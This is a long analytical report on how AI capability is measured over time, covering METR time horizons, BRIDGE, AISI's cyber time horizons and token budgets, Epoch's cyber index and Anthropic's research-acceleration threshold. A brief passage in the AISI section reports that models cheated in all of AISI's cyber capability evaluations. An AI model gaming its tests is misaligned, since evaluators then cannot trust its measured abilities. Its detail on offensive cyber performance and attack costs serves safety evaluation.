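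That post also questions timing only successful attempts. If half the people who try a task fail, the times of the other half understate how hard it is. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR ignores them because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. ErnestScribbler adds that if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short. This bias could alter the trend itself, and whether it exists can't be determined from the public data.

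The trend is less certain for the most recent models, which matter most for detecting an acceleration. An error shared by all agents does not change the slope of the trend, but METR found that noise in task lengths had little effect on 50% horizons until Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Adjusting Opus 4.6 for noise, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lengthens the doubling time between them from just over three months to just under four. That is still much shorter than seven months, so noise explains only part of the speed-up.

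### Whether every doubling is an equal gain

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, on which the step from 3 to 30 minutes is as long as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps add the same difficulty for AI. They replaced log t in the formula with a flexible curve, shared by all models, that converts human time into difficulty. Their second version also gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around this curve.

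Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do most half-hour tasks. The new curves predicted unseen results better than the common-slope formula on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

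Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them to time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the horizons from the common-slope formula. They matched those horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. The familiar chart may therefore be a better chart of ability than of hours. Its steady rise doesn't depend on the flat stretch, but the minutes it gives for a model from 2023 or 2024 can be quite inaccurate.

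No one knows whether the straight line continues beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again for longer tasks, a modest gain in ability could raise a model's horizon from two days to two weeks. METR's standard fit would not show the leveling off, because it assumes a straight line at all task lengths.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in 2025, applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Many of them report only a total score, which isn't enough to calculate both the horizon h and the slope β. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks and solved for the horizon that would produce the score.

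| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | |

On METR's own tasks, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. It was badly wrong on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where the real slope is much steeper than the assumed one. There it converted o4-mini's high score into a far longer horizon than the detailed results support.

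The idea of a time horizon does not work in some fields. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but this "horizon" of over 16 hours would not mean that the model could do 16 hours of work. A video's length has little effect on how hard a question is or how long a person needs to answer it, since the question may concern only a few moments of the video. Similarly, the price that clients paid for freelance programming jobs did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do them.

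METR therefore leaves out a benchmark if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28. Other evaluators should adopt a similar rule before publishing horizons in hours. The comparison also shows that a time horizon measured on software tasks can't stand in for measurements of other skills, including dangerous ones. Those skills need their own tasks and human completion times, which the UK AI Security Institute has collected for cyberattacks.

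### What hours explain and what they wrongly suggest

A reader with no statistics can understand from a horizon of 12 hours roughly what kind of work an agent can do, whereas an ECI score of 162 has meaning only in relation to other scores. A safety policy can also set a limit in advance, such as requiring certain precautions once agents can complete month-long projects, and the limit keeps its meaning when the tests change. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Making such a forecast with an abstract rating would require first deciding which score would be dangerous.

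The unit is also easy to misread. The hours measure how long people take to do the tasks, not how long an agent works alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a day and a half. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

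METR's task times reflect how long the work takes people who are new to the project. When METR tried the method on problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success rates fit the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor ten hours may therefore take someone who knows the code between half an hour and two hours.

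The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, the success rate fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness. AI systems showed no sign of improving more slowly on the messier tasks, but none of the tasks scored above 8.

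In one of METR's newer tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had not measured those horizons itself, so this is partly a criticism of the extrapolation. If the factor of 33 stayed constant, real work would lag the chart by only about 20 months at the recent pace, since 33 is about five doublings. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the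 extrapolation did. If that continues, the trend on METR's tasks will overstate both the length of horizons in real work and how fast they grow.

For dangerous tasks, a 50% time horizon can understate the risk, because an attacker who can run an agent many times may need only one success. How much repetition helps depends on whether failures are due to chance. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore raise its success rate on such tasks from about half to about two-thirds.

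## BRIDGE, which learns difficulty from AI results

METR's method needs a human working time for every task, and such times are costly to measure, above all for long tasks. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposed timing people on only some tasks and inferring the rest from AI results. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Build a response table of agents and tasks from several benchmarks. If an agent attempted a task several times, count it as solved if at least half the attempts succeeded.
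2. Fit the two-parameter model, which gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b and a slope.
3. Take the tasks with known human times and fit a straight line: log(human time) = slope × b + intercept.
4. Use the line to convert the difficulty of any other task into human time. An agent's 50% horizon is the human time at b = θ.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human times |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite | 170 tasks | Used to fit the line |
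| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software issues | Four broad bands, used as a check |
| Cybench | 13 hacking challenges | Time of the first human solver, used as a check |
| MLE-bench | 38 machine-learning competitions, each with three standards of success | None |
| GDPval | Work tasks from 44 occupations, graded by Gemini 3 Pro | None |

The table covers more than 160 agents, and about half its cells are filled.

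### From difficulty to minutes

On METR's tasks the line has an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26. Liu and colleagues don't give a number for the intercept, but any known point on the line can replace it. The best model of late 2025 had an ability that corresponds to a task of about two hours. A task three units easier would therefore take a person

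120 minutes / 2.26³ = 120 / 11.5 ≈ 10 minutes.

Comparing two benchmarks doesn't require the intercept. The average difficulty is 0.14 on SWE-bench Verified and −1.44 on METR's suite. This gap of 1.58 units means a typical SWE-bench issue should take a person about 3.6 times as long as a typical METR task.

Even with an R² of 0.81, errors on individual tasks can be large, because METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours. If task lengths typically differed from the average by a factor of 20, the line would typically be off by a factor of 3.7.

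### Accuracy on tasks outside the fit

On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE put 41.6% of tasks in the right time band. Liu and colleagues stress that this beats the alternatives they tried, such as asking GPT-5.2 to estimate the times, which got 6.6% right. But 261 of the 500 tasks are in the 15-minute to one-hour band, so putting every task there would get 52% right. BRIDGE correctly placed only 18% of the tasks in that band. It does carry some information about which tasks take longer, since its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.23.

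The result on Cybench was much better. For 12 of the 13 challenges, the predicted time was within a factor of two of the actual one. A simpler method, which estimated difficulty from the raw share of agents that solved each task, was that accurate for only two challenges and predicted times that were much too short. A high success rate didn't mean that the challenges were easy, because the agents tested on Cybench were mostly newer and stronger than those tested on METR's tasks, and BRIDGE corrects for this difference in skill.

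Thirteen tasks is a small sample, however, and Liu and colleagues had to leave out every challenge that no model solved, because its difficulty can't be estimated reliably. BRIDGE therefore can't estimate human completion times for tasks that today's agents can't solve, which are the ones METR most needs.

MLE-bench doesn't really test BRIDGE's predictions. BRIDGE predicts that winning a medal takes longer than making a valid entry, but any agent that wins a medal has also made a valid entry, so the order was guaranteed.

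### A doubling time of six months

To find the trend, Liu and colleagues took the best model from each two-month period and converted its ability into human time. The 50% horizon doubled about every six months between 2022 and the end of 2025, when it reached roughly two hours. The 80% horizon was then about 40 minutes.

BRIDGE's pace of progress is close to METR's, but its horizon estimates are lower. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in BRIDGE, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. BRIDGE's estimate of two hours is inside that interval, but the difference between the two estimates equals seven or eight months of progress at BRIDGE's pace.

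Few models connect the benchmarks. Only 14 had results on METR's tasks, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Six of the 14 also had results on SWE-bench Verified, and these six connect METR's human completion times to nearly all the other data. Claude Opus 4.5 was tested only on SWE-bench Verified, so its two-hour horizon is converted from its success at fixing software issues. BRIDGE also has no term for the scaffold, although more than 120 of the agents are SWE-bench entries with their own scaffolds.

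BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while the ECI ranked them the other way round. Liu and colleagues suspect that the choice of benchmarks explains the difference, which is plausible because Claude models do better on coding than their general ability would suggest.

### Four trajectories that fit the same data

A Bayesian reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, combines the two approaches. It keeps METR's human times but lets a task be harder or easier for AI than its length suggests:

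b = α + κ log t + ε

Here t is the human time, α and κ describe the line, and ε is the task's deviation from it, drawn from a normal distribution. The deviations were large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

The model estimates these difficulties together with each AI model's ability, which varies around a trend over release dates. If the trend is a straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. This is faster than BRIDGE's six months, partly because the reanalysis uses METR's newer results, which give more weight to the recent period of fast progress.

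The author also tried three curved trends. All four trends fit about equally well, each with an average squared error of 0.067 in its predicted probabilities, but their forecasts differ by years. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length.

| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
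| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never | |

The 125-year threshold matters because some forecasters use it to predict when AI will automate coding. METR's note on limitations similarly points out that one such forecast's date for an automated coder moves between 2028 and 2050, depending on how much faster each doubling is assumed to be than the last.

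A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the author refitted the trends to all the models, the trends still differed little, although every smooth curve fit poorly at a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Equal scores are weaker evidence than they seem because the comparison used leave-one-out scores, which measure how well a statistical model predicts a single hidden result. An AI model's other results already show how able it is, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. Epoch AI's test on the ECI suits the question better because it forecast later releases from earlier ones. The conclusion is probably still right, since even that test couldn't determine the exact form of the acceleration.

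### Success on a typical task and on all tasks of a given length

The reanalysis also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument depends on what "80% success on one-hour tasks" means. It can mean that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a one-hour task of average difficulty, or that it succeeds on 80% of attempts across all one-hour tasks, including unusually hard ones.

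Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours on typical tasks, and doubling a task's length halves its odds of success. Suppose also that a third of tasks are typical for their length, a third are as easy as typical tasks one-eighth as long, and a third are as hard as typical tasks eight times as long.

| | 60-minute tasks | 28-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy third | 97% | 99% |
| Typical third | 80% | 90% |
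| Hard third | 33% | 52% |
| Average | 70% | 80% |

The agent's 80% horizon is 60 minutes for typical tasks but only 28 minutes when success is averaged over all tasks. Easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones because success on them can't exceed 100%. At four hours, easy tasks raise the average as much as hard tasks lower it, so both 50% horizons are four hours.

The average is the better guide for someone who doesn't know in advance which tasks will be hard. In the reanalysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on average, while METR's figure is 15 minutes. For the best models of late 2025, the averaged horizon was about 6 minutes, which the author admits sounds short.

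In the discussion, the METR researcher pointed out that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so hard tasks already flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. METR's figure is therefore closer to the average than to the typical case. The author withdrew the claim that METR measures typical tasks but maintained that its figure represents neither the average nor the typical case.

A statistician who works with METR agreed that the average is the right target, but his own similar Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis exaggerates the spread in difficulty because it treats researchers' guesses about task length like measured times. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. If a guess is too short, the task wrongly looks unusually hard for AI.

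His explanation is reasonable, and two other checks count against a tenfold error. First, the spread in difficulty alone can't produce so large a gap. Even if an agent solved every task below its level and none above it, a 4.7-fold spread per standard deviation would separate the two 80% horizons by a factor of only 3.7. The rest presumably comes from the tasks' different slopes. Second, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) includes a local average of Claude Opus 4.6's actual success rates, which requires no assumption about typical tasks. This average implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, close to the 70 minutes from METR's standard curve.

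### How far the agreement confirms the trend

BRIDGE claims in its abstract to independently reproduce METR's exponential trend, but the reproduction is only partly independent. BRIDGE uses METR's tasks and times to convert difficulty into human time, and the reanalysis uses METR's data throughout. If one unit of difficulty really multiplied human time by 2 instead of 2.26, the same gains in ability would give a doubling time of about seven months instead of six.

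METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that the acceleration in 2025 could be misjudged if the length estimates for the longest tasks are consistently too high or too low. Such an error would affect all three methods, so their agreement doesn't rule it out.

The models in BRIDGE released after February 2025 had no results on METR's tasks, but their scores on other benchmarks imply that ability kept growing at a similar pace. This makes it unlikely that the trend is peculiar to METR's tasks, although most of the extra evidence still concerns software. The reanalysis shows that the recent doubling time holds under a more realistic model of difficulty, but that this doesn't determine future growth.

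### When AI difficulty and human time drift apart

The conversion works only while tasks that are equally hard for AI take people about equally long. This may already be untrue for software tasks. BRIDGE most often predicts that a SWE-bench issue would take between 4 and 15 minutes, but the benchmark's annotators judged that 61% would take more than 15 minutes.

MirrorCode, a test in which agents rewrite whole programs without seeing the original code, could widen the gap. Epoch AI believes its most complex tasks would take a human engineer months, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. If such a rewrite took a person 100 hours but agents solved it as often as METR's four-hour tasks, BRIDGE would record it as four hours of work. METR's method would record a success at 100 hours and lengthen the agent's horizon, even if the agent still failed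 most other tasks of that length. BRIDGE would give a more sensible estimate of general ability, but it would underestimate how long the task takes a person, so a safety limit set in hours could miss agents that already do weeks of work.

The opposite error arises with physical tasks. METR's note on limitations puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. If the best models completed a coffee task half the time, BRIDGE would estimate that it takes a human an hour or more.

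Evaluators can't yet predict which tasks will depart from the line. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to rate METR's longer tasks on about 25 features, such as whether an agent can easily check its own score, and compared the ratings with how much better or worse four recent models did than their horizons predicted. Only one feature, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant. The author still thinks that AI ability is uneven and suspects that the tasks were too similar to reveal the causes.

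Evaluators who use BRIDGE should therefore time people on a sample of tasks from every new benchmark and check whether the old line still fits. If the new tasks all fall on one side of it, that kind of work needs its own conversion. Repeating the check with each generation of agents would show whether the gap is growing. The ability ratings could still track progress in the meantime.

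## The UK AI Security Institute's measurements of cyber skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. For hacking, it publishes both raw success rates and time horizons calculated by METR's method. Comparing the two shows what adjusting for task difficulty adds to measurements of a dangerous skill.

### Raw success rates

AISI's main test, its narrow cyber suite, consists of 96 self-contained hacking challenges. AISI sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them. It uses 70 of the challenges for comparisons over time.

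| Level | Human experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best models' average success on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025. The odds of success therefore grew almost ninefold.

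No model completed any expert-level task before April 2025. AISI reported that a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Raw scores can't show whether this was a bigger advance than the one on apprentice tasks, because each level has its own scale.

Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level hacking competitions, is no longer useful for tracking the best models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says Mythos Preview has essentially saturated it.

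### Cyber time horizons

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, puts AISI's tasks on one scale by estimating how long each would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It gives each agent a simple scaffold and ends an attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It then estimates the agent's 80% horizon from the results.

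Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has a horizon of 16 minutes. If an attacker can try repeatedly, an 80% horizon understates the risk even more than a 50% horizon does.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. The chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes back to 2023, while the February estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Much of the difference may come from leaving out the slower early period, so the two estimates don't show that the pace nearly doubled over the winter. The February estimate is still evidence that progress was faster after late 2024. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result doesn't depend on any single model.

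Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI couldn't determine by how much. Only six tasks in the suite take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Like a perfect score on Codeforces problems, these results set little more than a lower limit on ability.

Even the lower limit is loose with so few tasks. A model that can solve only 61% of tasks this long would have a 5% chance of being able to solve all six in the sample. Repeating the same six tasks doesn't help much, because the uncertainty is about how the model would do on other tasks.

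AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test models on longer tasks. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The ranges had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could attack a well-protected network.

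AISI got these range results from a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one it first tested. The earlier version had weaker cyber results, so a trend with only one point per named model can miss progress between versions.

### Independent estimates of the pace

The firm Lyptus Research also applied METR's method to hacking tasks, with help from ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens. Both models were above the two fitted trend lines, according to a summary of Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452*.

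*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an earlier study that used five benchmarks and gave models one attempt per task. The table compares that study's estimates with AISI's, including one that AISI calculated from METR's data on software tasks.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | Since 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
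| Lyptus, cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Peters, cyber | Up to June 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| AISI from METR's data, software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Both AISI and Lyptus found faster growth in the recent period. Their agreement makes it less likely that the speed-up comes from one organisation's choice of tasks. It is weaker evidence that the method is sound, because both assume that human working time is a good measure of difficulty for AI.

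The two studies found fairly similar growth rates, but their horizons differed much more. Peters put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes in June 2025, while AISI put it at more than an hour in the middle of that year. The studies used different tasks, human times and test conditions. If a government had set a safety limit at a one-hour horizon, for example, the best models would have exceeded it by AISI's measurement but not by Peters's.

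### How the token budget changes the rating

Token limits used to matter less because older models soon got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes how this changed. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber skills, gave models much larger token budgets than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

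AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That gain, about 5 percentage points per doubling of the token budget, could change whether the model is considered dangerous. A single attempt at 50 million tokens is affordable, costing AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

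*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 of AISI's cyber tasks. All ten were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

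A token limit distorts time horizons in particular because longer tasks need more tokens, so the limit cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, compares 78 cyber tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks. In both sets, the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a human.

Suppose an agent can solve any task given enough tokens, and needs one million for each hour the task would take a human. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it solves only tasks of up to two and a half hours, so that is its measured horizon. With a limit of 50 million, the same agent has a measured horizon of 50 hours. A standard fit can't distinguish failures caused by the token limit from failures caused by a lack of skill, because both are entered in the response table as 0.

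With real agents, the differences are smaller but still large. The figures for GPT-5.3 Codex come from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study.

| Agent | Success rate | Horizon with small budget | Horizon with large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent model tested by AISI | 80% | 40 minutes (2.5 million tokens) | 4 hours (50 million) |
| AISI's estimate for the best models | 80% | 2 hours (2.5 million) | 14 hours (50 million) |
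| GPT-5.3 Codex, tested by Lyptus | 50% | 3.1 hours (2 million) | 10.5 hours (10 million) |

Part of the gain in the last row may be luck, because Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. If it had rerun every task, the model might have failed some that it had passed before.

The 14-hour estimate is also rough. It is longer than the longest task in the suite as AISI described it in May. AISI said then that success rates without the 2.5-million limit were too high to calculate a horizon. The later estimate uses a fit with a penalty, which can produce a finite horizon even when an agent solves almost every task. The 2-hour estimate is puzzling because Mythos Preview had solved every task of eight hours or more within the same limit. Failures on shorter tasks could have lowered the 80% horizon, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, but AISI doesn't say whether this happened.

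The token budget affects how fast measured time horizons grow as well as how long they are. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that growth was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower budget would become about 2.9 months at the higher one, so a low limit can hide an acceleration. As of autumn 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer horizon estimate.

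AISI has a good reason to keep the old budget limit, because raising it only for new models would exaggerate their progress. But a horizon measured under that limit is a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success across a range of budgets and comparing generations of models at the same budgets. For dangerous skills, it would make sense to extend the historical trend with the low-budget results and decide on precautions using the high-budget results.

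No rating can detect an ability that an agent doesn't show. An agent can also pass a task without having the skill it tests. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Epoch's cyber index and the open-weight lag

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI applies a modified form of the ECI's method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks, so it doesn't need data on how long tasks take humans. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

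This supports AISI's finding that both models exceeded the trend, although the index includes AISI's own tasks and ranges. It also shows how a rating model can overcome saturation. Some early comparisons found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, partly because both scored near the maximum on older tests and partly because some testers had used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview. Newer, harder benchmarks separated the two, and the Cyber-ECI put those benchmarks on the same scale as the older ones.

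Epoch also had to choose a maximum score for ExploitGym, one of the harder benchmarks, because the ExploitGym paper estimated that only 60% to 70% of the tasks were possible. Epoch treated a raw score of 65% as full marks, so a raw score of 50% became 77%. It found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, so the index is a weaker guide to skill at finding new ones.

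Epoch also uses the index to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, are behind closed ones. It takes the best open model's rating and finds when closed models first reached that level. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was at the level of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. A lag in months is more robust than a gap in points because it depends mainly on how the models rank, so stretching the ability scale would hardly change it.

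AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated a lag of four to seven months from raw scores. Raw scores are adequate here because every model attempted the same 70 tasks. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it on these tasks, but on the ranges it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

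In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The narrower gap may not last, because GLM-5.2 was compared with models released before the jump in April 2026. Later that July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was significantly below the newest frontier models.

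These comparisons give each model the same number of tokens, but the cost of those tokens differs. A 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. This would shorten the model's effective lag on tasks where repeated attempts help, but not on tasks beyond its ability.

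### A Rasch model of defensive tasks

Most cyber tests measure attack, but *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) measures defence, with 250 tasks based on real open-source software. The researchers put security flaws into the software, and agents had to find and repair them without knowing what or where they were. A repair counted only if it blocked the researchers' test attacks and left the software working. Eleven agents each made four attempts at every task, with an hour for each. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate, at 67.1% of attempts, and GLM 5.3 had the lowest, at 42.0%.

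The researchers also fitted a Rasch model, which placed agents and tasks on one scale. Because the response table was complete, the model ranked the agents in the same order as their raw success rates. They grouped the agents into three tiers and calculated each tier's chance of solving a task of median difficulty.

| Tier | Agents | Predicted success on the median task | Ability minus difficulty |
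|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 77% | 1.21 |
| Middle | 2 | 61% | 0.45 |
| Lower | 5 | 42% | −0.32 |

The steps between tiers are 16 and 19 percentage points, but each is about 0.77 units of ability, which roughly doubles the odds of success on any task.

In the fit, 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) have a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so the model gives that agent less than a 50% chance of solving each. Unlike Cybench, CWE-bench can therefore still measure considerably better agents, provided the hardest tasks, including 20 that no agent solved, are possible.

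A single ability rating per agent omits some of the information in the results. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 57.6% of attempts, compared with 64.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but it solved 73.6% of tasks at least once, compared with 72.8%. The Rasch model predicts that the agent with the higher rating will lead on both measures. The share of tasks solved at least once matters more when a user can check the results and keep trying.

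The ratings also depend on safety filters. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the developer's safety filter blocked it, so an agent with strict filters could get a low rating even if the underlying model was good at finding and repairing flaws.

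## Anthropic's index and the test for accelerating progress

AISI measures hacking skill directly, by giving agents hacking tasks. Anthropic uses a general index to look for something harder to test, which is whether AI is speeding up its own development. If each model helps researchers build the next one sooner, progress could become fast enough to threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, therefore sets a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if either of these is true:

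- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- It dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace, for reasons related to the automation of AI research.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the second condition as roughly two years of progress in one year. The company wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

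### Why a steady trend says more than a bend

If AI were doubling the pace of research, Anthropic's models should be improving faster than before. A steady trend is therefore evidence that AI isn't doubling the pace. A faster trend is harder to interpret, because more staff, more computing power or a human discovery could also cause it. Anthropic uses its index to rule out an acceleration, and if it finds an acceleration, it investigates the cause.

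Even a steady trend can't completely rule out AI-driven acceleration. Suppose progress without AI help would have slowed from 14 index points a year to 7 because the remaining ideas were harder to find. If AI doubled the pace, models would still improve by 14 points a year and the trend would look unchanged. This is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic expects diminishing returns to research effort.

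A set of research tasks once provided more direct evidence. A model that failed them lacked skills it would probably need to speed up research. The table shows recent results from Anthropic's system cards and the level the company equates with a given amount of human work.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a computing kernel faster | 399× | 431× | 449× | 300× = 40 hours |
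| Time-series forecasting (error, lower is better) | 4.55 | 4.51 | 5.68 | 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Making language-model training faster | 61× | 70× | 69× | 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 30.9 | 29.5 | 31.3 | 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 77% | 85% | 81% | 90% = 40 hours |

Models now pass nearly all of these levels, so Anthropic no longer relies on the tasks to rule anything out. In June 2026 Anthropic also discovered that it had run the language-model training task on several types of processor, which made the results less reliable than they looked. Repeating the runs on one type raised Mythos Preview's result by 43% and Claude Opus 4.6's by 2%. Uneven errors like these can make progress appear to speed up or slow down even if the models are improving steadily.

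### How Anthropic built the AECI

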